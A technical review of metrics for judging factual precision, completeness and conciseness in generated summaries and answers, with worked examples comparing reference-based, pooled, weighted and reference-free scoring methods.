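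PARENT without table recall would work in much the same way, but Dhingra and colleagues found that removing table recall lowered the metric's average correlation with human scores from 0.84 to 0.33. Their workers evidently valued information from the table that the references lacked. But WikiBio infoboxes have only about 12 filled fields on average, so a sentence or two can cover an entire table and remain readable. Covering every fact in a 50-page report would make a text too long to be a summary, so for long documents, recall should measure how many of the important facts a summary covers rather than how much of the source it covers.

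### Reporting separate scores

A single combined score also hides trade-offs that matter to users. In an exploratory test, Dua and colleagues had a language model compare the discharge summaries by Llama and Med42 for each admission. It chose Med42 as omitting fewer supported facts in 98 cases and Llama in 48. It chose Llama as adding fewer supported facts beyond the reference in 159 cases and Med42 in 21. Neither model had a clear lead in overall quality. The better choice for a hospital would depend on whether its doctors mind omissions more than extra reading.

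Several recent methods therefore report faithfulness, completeness and conciseness separately. Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, start from a list of *key facts*, usually written by people, and calculate

faithfulness = sentences without a factual error ÷ all sentences in the summary

completeness = key facts that the summary contains ÷ all key facts

conciseness = sentences that contain at least one key fact ÷ all sentences in the summary

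Their example is a three-sentence summary of an article about cheap holidays in Bulgaria. One sentence is free of errors, so faithfulness is 0.33. Two sentences contain key facts, so conciseness is 0.67. Together, those two cover three of the four key facts, so completeness is 0.75.

Faithfulness depends on the source, so a useful fact that the list lacks does no harm there. Conciseness depends on the list, and a sentence that contains only such a fact lowers it. Because the unit is the sentence, however, the result also depends on how the writer groups facts. Suppose that the 8 reference facts are the key facts, and that systems A and C write either one fact per sentence or two, pairing each unmatched fact with a matched one:

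| | A, one fact per sentence | A, two facts per sentence | C, one fact per sentence | C, two facts per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Completeness | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Conciseness | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With longer sentences, both summaries appear perfectly concise, although their content hasn't changed. C's faithfulness also falls to zero, because every sentence now contains an invented fact. An evaluator can avoid both problems by counting facts instead of sentences.

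*DocLens* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does count facts. It evaluates medical texts, such as notes written from a conversation between a doctor and a patient. Its *claim recall* and *claim precision* are the same as reference recall and reference precision, and it uses claim precision to measure conciseness. For attribution, the system must cite sentences in the source, and *citation recall* is the share of its statements that the cited sentences fully support. Summaries A and C would both have a claim precision of 0.50. If every fact were a separate statement and A cited the right sentences for its ten supported facts, citation recall would be 0.83 for A and 0.50 for C.

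Xie and colleagues justify claim precision by assuming that the reference contains only salient information, but that assumption supports recall. Precision also requires the reference to contain all the salient information, and the reference in the worked example omits the length of the bridge closure.

*TracSum* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to summaries of medical abstracts that cover one aspect of a trial at a time, such as side effects or length of treatment. Its version is stricter, because a citation counts as correct only if the cited sentence supports the summary and the reference cites the same sentence. A system that adds a correct, properly cited fact missing from the reference can therefore lose points for both the fact and the citation. Chu and colleagues report that models generally score lower on conciseness than on completeness, and suggest that the models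 tend to go beyond the scope of the reference. The scores alone do not show whether readers would object to the added content.

Even separating supported from unsupported facts does not guarantee a sensible ranking. Dua and colleagues summarise agreement on facts that the source supports with an overlap score:

overlap = matched ÷ (reference facts + generated facts − matched)

where all three counts exclude unsupported facts. This gives A 6 ÷ (8 + 10 − 6), or 0.50, because its four supported additions enlarge the denominator. B and C both get 6 ÷ (8 + 6 − 6), or 0.75, because C's inventions are not part of the calculation. A second overlap score covers unsupported facts, but it is zero for both A and C and undefined for B. Anyone who looked only at the two scores would conclude that C was better than A. Dua and colleagues treat the full counts of matches, omissions and additions as their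 main result, and those counts do show the difference.

The effect on a useful fact that the source supports and the reference lacks varies from score to score:

| Score | Effect of the fact |
|---|---|
| PARENT precision | Earns credit if its words are in the table |
| DCScore precision and recall | Raises both, unless they are already perfect |
| FineSurE faithfulness | Counts as correct |
| FineSurE conciseness | Lowers the score unless its sentence also contains a key fact |
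| DocLens claim precision | Counts as an error |
| DocLens citation recall | Counts as correct if the cited sentences support it |
| TracSum claim precision | Counts as an error |
| TracSum citation precision | Its citation counts as an error unless the reference cites the same sentence |
| Overlap on supported facts (Dua and colleagues) | Lowers the score |

In all three methods that use a "conciseness" score, the score can fall when a system adds something readers need, even though the name suggests a measure of unnecessary words. Evaluators who report it should call it agreement with the reference or the key-fact list.

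### When a fuller reference can replace the source check

In *PoSh*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) deliberately take the opposite approach, using a metric for image descriptions that counts anything in the description but not in the reference as a mistake. They argue that there is no single correct way to describe an image, particularly for blind readers, whose needs depend on the context, and that an expert's reference shows what is appropriate. They also worry that a judge without a reference may have the same weaknesses as the model it is checking and so accept its errors.

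This approach is easier to defend with these references than with one-sentence captions. Experts wrote them for 1,750 works in the US National Gallery of Art, following accessibility guidelines. The references average 251 words and describe clothing, posture, position and gaze so thoroughly that a detail they lack is more likely to be wrong. The matching is also flexible, so a description that lists three people separately isn't penalized if the reference calls them a "trio".

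Art history students then judged four models' descriptions of 100 of the works, using both the image and the reference. PoSh's rank correlation with their judgements was 0.05 higher than that of the best alternatives that use openly available models, and it also did better than GPT-4o as a judge. A metric that doesn't use the image can therefore follow informed human judgement fairly well when the references are exhaustive. References as short as the 21-word descriptions of medical reports in the study by Moramarco and colleagues leave out too much for this to work.

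### What the agreement figures measure

Many papers support their scores by reporting agreement with people, but this agreement often shows only that a judge applies a rule as a person would, not that the rule matches what readers want. In Song and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's scores for individual summaries correlated with human scores at 0.83 for faithfulness, 0.69 for completeness and 0.51 for conciseness. When GPT-4 also wrote the key facts, the last two fell to 0.57 and 0.44. The human scores come from applying the same formulas to people's labels. If a summary contains a useful fact that is not on the list of key facts, both the person and the model mark its sentence as superfluous, and their agreement counts as evidence for the metric.

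The test of TracSum has the same limitation and is much smaller. One annotator scored summaries of ten abstracts by following the metric's own procedure. The average rank correlation between the annotator's scores and the automatic ones was 0.61 when the judge was TRUE, an older model trained to decide whether one text supports another, 0.71 with Mistral Large and 0.80 with GPT-4o. Chu and colleagues show that the choice of judge matters, but they don't show that claim precision identifies facts that readers don't want.

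Xie and colleagues asked medical experts what share of the reference's facts each note in a pair contained, and which note was more complete. The first question again matches the definition of claim recall, which had rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.73 with the experts' percentages for two sections of the notes, against 0.33 and −0.39 for ROUGE. Claim recall also agreed with the experts much better than ROUGE did on the second question, which is closer to a reader's judgement. However, the experts could see the reference and its list of facts, and they judged only pairs of notes on which two metrics disagreed. Xie and colleagues did not run a corresponding test of claim precision, the score that an incomplete reference affects most.

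Agreement on the basic check against the source is more encouraging. Five clinicians reviewed decisions by the judge that Dua and colleagues used. They agreed with 19 of 20 decisions on whether the notes supported a fact, and with 19 of 20 on whether the other summary contained it. The sample is tiny, and because each clinician reviewed a different admission, it can't show how often clinicians would agree with each other. In a larger check of about 800 decisions of each kind, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 88% of the judge's decisions on support and 89.5% of those on matching.

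## Building a fuller list of reference facts

Checking facts against the source fixes precision, but recall still depends on a reference that omits useful facts. With source precision, summary B still leads A by 0.86 to 0.79, although only A gives the council's vote and the length of the bridge closure. The evaluator can correct this by adding the missing facts to the reference, taking them from more human writers, the summaries under test or the source itself.

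### Weighting facts by how many people mention them

Nenkova and Passonneau introduced the *pyramid method* in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, which uses several reference summaries instead of one. Annotators list the facts in a set of human summaries of the same material and weight each fact by the number of summaries that contain it. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007) give an example in *The Pyramid Method* from six summaries of an industrial espionage case. All six mention that a manager named Lopez left General Motors for Volkswagen, so that fact has a weight of 6. Three give the date, March 1993, so the date has a weight of 3. The method is called a pyramid because usually a few facts have high weights and many have a weight of 1.

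The score compares a summary with the best one possible at its size:

pyramid score = total weight of the summary's facts ÷ highest total weight possible with the same number of facts

Suppose four people's summaries contain two facts of weight 4, three of weight 3, three of weight 2 and five of weight 1. A generated summary states five facts. One has a weight of 4, two have a weight of 3, one has a weight of 1, and the last is in none of the references, so its weight is 0. These weights total 11. The five highest weights available total 17, so the score is 11 ÷ 17, or 0.65.

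This score still penalizes extra detail. If the system adds another accurate fact that none of the four people mentioned, its total stays at 11, but the highest possible total for six facts is 19, so the score falls to 0.58. Even adding a fact that one of the four mentioned would lower the score, to 12 ÷ 19, or 0.63. Nenkova and colleagues therefore also define a modified score, which is closer to recall. Its denominator is based on the average number of facts in the references instead of the number in the generated summary. In the example, that average is 7 and the highest possible total for seven facts is 21, so the summary scores 0.52 however many unlisted facts it adds.

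Both versions were tested at the 2005 Document Understanding Conference, where 25 systems wrote 250-word summaries on 20 topics. The modified score correlated at 0.81 and 0.90 with two assessors' ratings of how well the summaries met the request, compared with 0.77 and 0.86 for the original. ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs and also used several references, reached 0.92 and 0.88. Matching facts by hand therefore had no clear advantage over counting word pairs for ranking whole systems. But it gives developers a list of the important facts missing from each summary, which a ROUGE score does not.

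### How many references are enough

Nenkova and Passonneau collected ten 100-word summaries for each of three sets of about ten news articles. They scored each summary against every possible combination of the others, using one to nine references at a time. With a single reference, a summary's score could vary by as much as 0.5 depending on who had written the reference. They took the result with nine references as correct and treated differences of less than 0.06 as ties, because two annotators' scores for the same summary could differ by about that much.

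| References | Comparisons of two summaries that came out wrong | Clear differences that came out reversed | Rank correlation with nine references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 8% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 26% | 3% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 18% | 1% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 14% | 0% | 0.87 |
| 5 | 10% | 0% | 1.00 |

Most of the wrong comparisons were mild, such as finding a tie where nine references showed a difference. Nenkova and Passonneau concluded that four or five references were enough for this material. The table somewhat overstates how reliable the smaller sets are, because the nine references include each smaller set, so agreement has to rise as the sets grow. Two independent sets of five would probably agree less.

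Teufel and van Halteren wanted far more references, 20 to 30 by Nenkova and colleagues' account. The two groups had different standards for agreement. If six systems score 0.69, 0.68, 0.67, 0.66, 0.65 and 0.64 against one set of references, and the same scores in reverse order against another, the rank correlation is −1, the worst possible, but under the 0.06 rule all six are tied both times. A handful of references can show that one system is clearly better than another, but putting closely matched systems in the right order takes many more.

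Too few references can also give important facts too little weight. One human summary of articles about a crisis at Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against three references but 0.52 against nine. It lacked four facts that had low weights in the first three references but appeared in at least six of the nine. One of these was the airline's failed rescue talks with Cathay Pacific.

The main drawback is the time required. Experts spend one to four hours on each of the legal case summaries that *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) uses as references, so five per case would take 5 to 20 hours, not counting the time to list the facts. Another drawback is that facts get higher weights when they interest most writers. If one engineer and four journalists summarise the bridge report, a fact that only engineers care about will have a weight of 1. The list also remains incomplete, since new writers keep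 adding facts.

### Pooling the facts in the summaries under test

It takes less work to use the summaries the systems have already written. The evaluator collects the facts in them that are missing from the reference, keeps those the source supports, and asks a judge which of these a good summary should contain. The judge should not know which system stated each fact. The evaluator then adds the accepted facts to the reference used for every system, a procedure known as *pooling*.

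In the worked example, only A has unmatched facts that the source supports. A judge who accepts the vote and the length of the closure, but rejects the starting time and the reading of the minutes, extends the reference from 8 facts to 10. A contains 8 of them, so its recall is 0.80. B and C contain 6, so theirs is 0.60. The table combines recall with source precision, which is still 0.83 for A, 1.00 for B and 0.50 for C, and shows what happens if the judge accepts fewer or more of A's additions:

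| Additions accepted | Facts in the list | Recall, A | Recall, B and C | F1, A | F1, B | F1, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

A leads if two additions are accepted, A and B are almost tied if one is, and B leads if none are. We can check in the source whether the council voted seven to two, but not whether a reader needs to know it. A resident who drives over the bridge and a historian of the council could both apply the procedure correctly and still rank the systems differently. It is therefore worth having two people judge usefulness separately to see whether the ranking changes.

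Pooling is also unfair to systems that did not contribute to the pool. Researchers know this problem from search engine evaluation at TREC, which has long used pooling. Assessors typically judge the top 100 documents from each participating system and treat all others as irrelevant. Pavlu, Rajput and colleagues, in *IR System Evaluation using Nugget-based Test Collections*, point out that a test collection can be accurate for the systems that contributed but inaccurate for a new one, which may find relevant documents that nobody has assessed.

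The same can happen with facts. Suppose we score a fourth system, D, after the pool has closed. Its summary has 8 facts, all supported by the source. Six are the usual matched facts, and two are useful ones that A, B and C all lack.

| | F1, A | F1, D |
|---|---|---|
| D outside the pool (10 facts in the list) | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| D inside the pool (12 facts in the list) | 0.74 | 0.80 |

D scores lower than A only because it was added after the list was built. To score D fairly, the evaluator has to judge its unmatched facts too, extend the list and rescore every system. The new scores aren't comparable with the old ones, so anyone publishing a score should state which version of the list they used.

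An evaluator can estimate this bias without waiting for a new system. For each system, they remove the facts that only that system contributed and rescore all the systems. Removing A's two additions returns A's score to 0.79 and B's to 0.86, so A led only because of facts that it added to the list itself. The lead may still be deserved, but a similar system whose summaries were not pooled would not have had it.

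Pavlu and colleagues argue that a nearly complete list of facts is easier to build than a nearly complete list of documents, because many documents repeat the same facts. In 2011 a search for "Barack Obama" returned 233 million results, most of which probably contained nothing beyond the standard biography. The argument is weaker for summaries, which can differ in minor details as well as in the main facts.

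Pooled facts should not receive pyramid weights either. Nenkova and colleagues note that a fact's appearance in system output is not evidence that people find it important. Five systems built on the same language model might all repeat the same trivial detail. Pooling also misses any fact that every system leaves out. If the source gives the cost of the bridge repair and no summary mentions it, the judge never sees that fact.

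### Drawing the list from the source

To find facts that every summary missed, someone has to go back to the source, and language models have made this much cheaper. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated TREC's older method of listing vital and optional facts. Their program, AutoNuggetizer, evaluates answers of up to 400 words that systems write after searching a large collection of web pages. It works as follows:

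1. GPT-4o reads the passages relevant to a question and keeps updating a list of up to 30 facts, in order of importance.
2. It labels each fact "vital" or "okay", and the program keeps the top 20.
3. For each answer, it decides whether the text supports each fact fully, partly or not at all.

The main score is the share of vital facts that the answer fully supports. It measures only recall, so false statements and accurate extra facts don't affect it.

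Assessors at NIST evaluated 45 sets of answers by hand for comparison. For 36 questions they edited a list of facts that GPT-4o had drafted, which took about an hour per question. For another 20 they wrote the list themselves, which took about two and a half hours each. Pradeep and colleagues then compared the resulting rankings of systems using Kendall's tau, which ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

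The fully automatic ranking had a tau of 0.887 with the ranking from edited lists and 0.727 with the ranking from handwritten lists. Ignoring ties, it agreed with them on about 94% and 86% of pairs, respectively. Part of the difference comes from the smaller number of questions with handwritten lists, since tau with edited lists was 0.826 on a subset of 20 questions. The assessors who edited a machine's draft may also have kept its choices, which would make the 0.887 too favourable.

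Agreement on individual questions was much weaker, with an average tau between 0.36 and 0.54, or agreement on about 68% to 77% of pairs. The automatic lists can therefore show which system is better overall, but they don't reliably show what is wrong with a particular answer. Keeping the edited lists and automating only the matching raised the average tau for individual questions from 0.49 to 0.66 on the vital score. This suits an evaluator with limited staff, because people write each list only once, while the matching has to be repeated for every system.

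### What a short list leaves out

A list drawn from the source can also be incomplete if it is limited to 20 or 30 facts. Xu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *RAVine*, criticise AutoNuggetizer for this limit and for repeatedly updating its list, which can overwrite important facts found earlier. They used 84 questions from the same TREC task. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash extract facts from the relevant passages of one web page at a time, then used a clustering program to group similar facts for the model to merge. This method also keeps every fact linked to the pages it came from.

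For 95% of the questions, this produced no more than about 109 facts, of which about 56 or fewer were vital. Xu and colleagues therefore set their own limit at 60. Typical questions produced fewer than 109 facts, but AutoNuggetizer's limit of 20 still seems to matter often, because its lists average 18.7. Assessors who wrote lists by hand under the same limit averaged 13.7 facts, so some of the facts the limit removes are probably ones a person would not have listed.

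A short list does the most harm when systems choose different facts. Suppose a source contains 60 useful facts and the reference list includes only 20 of them. One answer states 15 useful facts, all on the list. Another states 20, of which 5 are on the list. The first answer has higher recall against the short list (0.75 versus 0.25), but the second has higher recall against the full list (0.33 versus 0.25).

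A long list has the opposite problem. RAVine's prompt asks for facts of about ten words, so 60 of them would fill 600 words, and a good 400-word answer could not include them all. Xu and colleagues reduce this effect by giving "okay" facts half the weight of vital ones:

completeness = (vital points + 0.5 × okay points) ÷ (vital facts + 0.5 × okay facts)

A fully supported fact earns one point and a partly supported fact earns half a point. Even with partial credit, a completeness score of 0.40 may be due to the length limit as much as to poor selection of facts.

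### A checklist filled in from one summary

For documents that always contain the same kinds of information, experts can decide in advance what a summary should cover. GAVEL uses a checklist of 26 items for civil rights lawsuits, such as the filing date, the remedy sought and the terms of any settlement. A language model finds the values for each item in the generated summary and the expert's summary, then compares them.

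The checklist standardises the questions, but the answers still come from a single human summary. If the expert left out the date of a settlement and the generated summary gives it correctly, the date counts against precision. This probably happens often, because Dou and colleagues gave the models the checklist definitions, which encouraged them to fill in every item.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score of the 12 models tested, with a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.55. Dou and colleagues conclude that models omit information more often than they invent it. The recall figures show frequent omissions, at least relative to the experts' summaries, but the precision figures don't measure how much the models invented. Length also seems to affect precision. GPT-5 wrote the longest summaries, averaging 943 words, and had the lowest precision, 0.55. Qwen3 30B-A3B averaged 293 words and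 had the highest precision, 0.69.

Experts also include facts that no checklist item covers. Dou and colleagues found such facts in 78% of the human summaries, with an average of 6.8, and scored them separately. The best model, GPT-4.1, reached an F1 of 0.17 on them, so models and experts rarely choose the same additional details.

A second tool, GAVEL-Agent, searches the court documents for the checklist items and records a quotation and its location for every value. It could find values the expert left out, but Dou and colleagues grade it against values from human summaries, so these correct additions also count as errors. The best method for extracting values directly from the documents scored 0.47, compared with 0.72 for extracting them from the human summary. Correct additions may account for some of that gap. An evaluator could check the quotations and add the confirmed values to the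 reference, as with pooling.

### Weighting facts by importance

All these methods require someone to decide where the list ends. Weights make that decision less abrupt, because a doubtful fact can join the list and count for little. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, have a language model extract facts from retrieved documents and rate each one from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question (r) and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic (s). The ratings determine the fact's importance:

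importance = α(r − 1) ÷ 4 + β(s − 1) ÷ 4

weighted recall = total importance of the facts covered ÷ total importance of all facts in the list

The parameters α and β set how much each rating counts. If both are 1, a fact rated 5 on both scales has an importance of 2, one rated 3 has an importance of 1, and one rated 1 has no effect.

In the worked example, suppose that the five vital facts get 5 on both scales, the three optional ones get 3, and A's two trivial additions get 1. The scores then depend on how the model rates A's two useful additions:

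| Rating of the two useful additions | Weighted recall, A | Weighted recall, B | F1, A | F1, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 on both scales | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 3 on both scales | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 5 on both scales | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

Changing the rating from 2 to 3 puts A ahead, so the ranking still depends on a judgement of usefulness. That judgement now comes from a language model, and Jafari and colleagues do not report how well its ratings match people's.

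The paper reports tests of six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on three collections of questions. The models covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full list. The paper also concludes that models do better on precision than on recall, but its results are mixed. On LongFact, a collection of questions on 38 topics, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Precision on biographies was only 0.06 to 0.14, and claims were more often unsupported by the retrieved evidence than contradicted by it. Some of these unsupported claims may be true but missing from the retrieved pages, so an evaluator who builds a list from search results can still mark true claims as errors because the list is incomplete.

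Two papers from 2025 each contain part of this approach. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry et al.) measures how many of the facts in a collection of source texts an answer covers, counting every fact equally. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi et al.) weights claims by importance, but does so to measure precision.

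Weighting precision by importance also prevents a summary from offsetting its mistakes with trivial facts. In a simple version, suppose that A's wrong starting month for the repair has an importance of 2, while the bridge's age and the two useful additions each have an importance of 1. The supported facts in A then have a total importance of 12 out of 15, so weighted precision is 0.80. Adding 40 trivial facts with an importance of 0 leaves it at 0.80, whereas ordinary source precision would rise from 0.83 to 0.96.

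### Replacing the list with a number

Sometimes there is no practical way to list the facts that an answer should contain, for example when the question is as open as "Tell me about the Moon". Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form Factuality in Large Language Models*, replace the list with K, the number of true facts that a reader is assumed to want. Their program, SAFE, checks each claim in an answer using web searches. If an answer contains n claims and S of them have support, then

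precision = S ÷ n

recall at K = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two. As long as S is no greater than K, it simplifies to 2S ÷ (n + K). Using the source instead of web searches to check the worked example, S is 10 for A and 6 for both B and C:

| K | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

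B wins if K is 7 or less, and A wins if it is 8 or more, so the choice of K decides the winner. A value of K is reasonable if it reflects how much detail readers have asked for. Jafari and colleagues object to setting K to the median number of claims that a group of models produces, because that number depends on the models under test. If the other models became wordier, K would rise and a concise system would lose recall without having changed.

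F1@K also gives all supported facts equal weight. At K = 10, system C can raise its score from 0.55 to 0.77, just above B's 0.75, by adding four trivial facts from the source without removing any of its six invented facts.

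## Scoring without a reference

An evaluator can also skip the reference facts and only check each fact in the generated summary against the source or other evidence. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) attributes the growth of such methods to the cost of references and to tasks, such as replying in a conversation, for which references are hard to write.

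Without a reference, the summaries in the worked example are scored on source precision alone, which gives A 0.83, B 1.00 and C 0.50. This guides the developer of system A better than F1 did. Deleting the incorrect starting month raises A's score to 0.91, while deleting the council's vote lowers it to 0.82. Scoring against the reference rewarded both deletions equally. But B gets a perfect source precision score despite lacking a vital fact.

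### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern for many later metrics of this kind. They asked three language models for biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into facts and looked for every fact in Wikipedia. The score for one biography is

FActScore = facts that Wikipedia supports ÷ all facts in the biography

and a model's score is the average over the biographies it agreed to write. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. These models are long out of date, but the method is still in use.

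A low FActScore does not always mean that a text contains false statements. The denominator includes facts that the annotators marked as irrelevant, and PerplexityAI, which often copied search results, produced more irrelevant facts than unsupported ones. Wikipedia also has gaps. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts and found seven, such as an actor's donations to charity, that were missing from the relevant page but that the annotators thought it would have mentioned if true. Such gaps matter less for summaries that have to stay within their source.

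To avoid paying annotators about $4 per biography, the researchers automated both steps. One model splits the text into facts, a search program finds relevant passages in Wikipedia, and another model labels each fact true or false. For each of the three systems, some version of this automated method came within 2 percentage points of the human score, but no single version did so for all three. One version was at most 1.4 points off for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI.

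The automatic version also showed that texts with similar precision can differ widely in how much they tell the reader. Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two small models of the time, both scored about 40%, but Alpaca's biographies averaged 17 facts and Vicuna's 46. That is roughly 7 supported facts per biography for Alpaca and 18 for Vicuna. In another example, a biography of Mary I of England had high precision but never explained how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of facts and the share of refusals alongside the score.

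Even those two figures can mislead if a model repeats itself. *Core* (2024) notes that stating "Biden is a human" ten times would give perfect precision, and proposes counting only claims that are informative and unique. Checking facts one at a time can also miss errors in how they are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a biography with a FActScore of 100% that mixes up two men called Dick Hanley, one from American football and the other a swimmer. Meeting minutes could contain the same kind of error if two speakers share a surname.

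### A test with a complete list of facts

To measure how much models omit, an evaluator needs a list of everything they could usefully have said. F1@K replaces that list with a number. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) instead uses data from which a program can derive the whole list, which the paper calls a complete oracle.

Each test case gives a model the timing data for part of a Formula 1 race and asks it to explain a decision. For a tyre strategy, the full list of facts contains the number of stops, their laps, the changes of tyre type and the finishing position. For an undercut, in which a driver stops before a rival to gain time on fresh tyres, it contains both drivers' stopping laps, the move, its outcome and the time gained. A language model extracts claims of these types from the explanation, and a program checks them against the data. Precision is source precision,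 and recall is the share of the full list that the explanation states correctly.

The full collection has 7,253 cases from 157 races. Santillana tested six models on a sample of 207 cases in English, Spanish and Portuguese. These are the English and Portuguese results:

| | Precision, English | Recall, English | F1, English | Precision, Portuguese | Recall, Portuguese | F1, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
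| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.861 | 0.528 | 0.654 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.824 | 0.469 | 0.598 | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.820 | 0.420 | 0.555 | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.818 | 0.763 | 0.790 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |

In Portuguese, Grok had the highest precision, 0.89, but it covered only 0.46 of the facts and had the lowest F1. The paper makes this its main result, but GPT-5.5 was only 0.001 behind Grok on precision, and five of the six models had F1 scores between 0.61 and 0.65. Claude's result is more convincing. It had the lowest precision in Portuguese but the highest F1 by a wide margin, because it covered 0.84 of the facts while the others covered about half. It also had the lowest precision and the highest F1 in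 Spanish.

In English, by contrast, the two most precise models, Claude and Grok, also had the two highest F1 scores, though in reverse order. Ranking by precision alone would have misplaced DeepSeek most, since it was last by precision and third by F1. However, the English scores do not all cover the same cases. A safety filter on the platform that hosted Grok and DeepSeek blocked 71 English inputs, about a third of the sample, and Santillana left these out for those two models only.

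The models might have omitted facts only because the prompt didn't ask for all of them. Santillana therefore repeated the English test on five of the models, excluding Claude, using a prompt that asked for every fact the data could support. Mean recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, while precision held steady or rose for every model. The paper concludes that prompting does not explain the omissions.

That conclusion is hard to accept from these numbers. Recall rose by about 0.1 for Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini, as expected, but fell by 0.10 for GPT-5.5, by 0.19 for DeepSeek and by 0.57 for Grok, from 0.84 to 0.27. Grok accounts for most of the fall in the mean, which without it goes from 0.55 to 0.52. It would be strange for a model to state a third as many of the facts because it was asked for all of them. Santillana warns elsewhere in the paper that failed requests to the claim extractor can silently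 count as zero, and that this briefly reversed a ranking until the affected cases were rescored. Santillana does not report that this happened in the prompt test, but such a fault would produce the same pattern.

A second test used US weather records, which list temperature, wind, chance of rain and sky conditions. In English, DeepSeek was the least precise of five models (0.86), but it covered 0.85 of the facts and had the highest F1. Grok was the most precise (0.945) but covered 0.51 of the facts. The finding that the most precise system can omit about half the facts therefore does not depend on one sport or on the filtered cases.

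The list was no longer complete once the task became more open. Asked to recap a whole race, DeepSeek had a recall of 0.42 and a precision of only 0.49, partly because it made many narrative claims that could not be confirmed from the data, some of which may have been true. The extractor also skips types of claims it does not cover, so one explanation got perfect precision even though it named a driver and described an effect on the title fight, neither of which was in the data.

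The study has one author and used no human judges. Its scores correlated at 0.55 with those of another language model on 120 explanations. The ranking of the systems was the same with either of two language models as the claim extractor, which makes it less likely that the results depend on one particular extractor.

Santillana also used the checker to improve the explanations. Feeding its verdicts back to GPT-5.4 mini raised precision from 0.64 to 0.88 without any training. A version of Llama with only a billion parameters, trained on template explanations that state the key facts, reached an F1 of 0.98 in English, well above every model in the table. These methods are useful to a developer who wants accurate explanations, but a system improved this way may be no better in respects the checker doesn't cover.

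### When the metric is itself a summariser

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that this weakness affects every metric that works without a reference. A summariser assigns scores to possible summaries of a source and outputs one with a high score. A reference-free metric, M, also takes a source, x, and a summary, y, and returns a score. It could therefore write summaries itself, by searching for

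best summary = the y that maximises M(x, y)

A system can use a reference-free metric to search for the summary that scores highest on it. No other system can beat that score, even if people would find the summary poor. A system cannot run this search with a reference-based metric, because it does not have the reference when it writes.

For some metrics, the equivalence is literal. Son, Park and colleagues (2022), in *HaRiM+*, score a summary with BART, a summarisation model. For each token, they compare how probable BART finds it with the source (p) and with an empty source (q):

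risk = (1 − p) × (1 − (p − q))

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.3, the source makes the token much more likely and the risk is 0.04. If both are 0.3, the source doesn't change the token's probability and the risk is 0.70. The final score is the average log-probability of the tokens minus seven times the average risk. It agreed with human judgements better than rival metrics did on most tests with CNN/DailyMail articles, but it clearly favours summaries like those BART would write.

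Deutsch and colleagues tested the argument on two translation metrics and on QuestEval, a metric for summaries. QuestEval generates questions from the source and the summary and checks whether the other text answers them correctly. They built summaries by repeatedly adding whichever source sentence raised the QuestEval score most. These summaries got the highest QuestEval scores in both collections tested, but their ROUGE scores were among the worst in one of them. A translation metric scored "he has only one powerful cat" higher than a correct human translation of a German sentence about a hangover, because the German word for "hangover" can also mean "cat".

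Scoring all the other systems against the output that each metric rated highest, as if it were a reference, gave results that correlated with the metric's own scores at 0.88 for QuestEval and at 0.95 and 0.92 for the translation metrics. An evaluator who drops the human reference because it omits things may therefore be relying on a hidden, machine-written reference that has its own omissions.

The evidence is weaker for summaries than for translation. Deutsch and colleagues used ROUGE rather than human ratings to argue that the optimised summaries are poor, and ROUGE penalizes good content that the reference lacks. They also criticize QuestEval for scoring nearly every system above the human references. But those references came from CNN/DailyMail, where some contain hyperlinks and clickbait, so the systems' summaries may sometimes have deserved the higher score.

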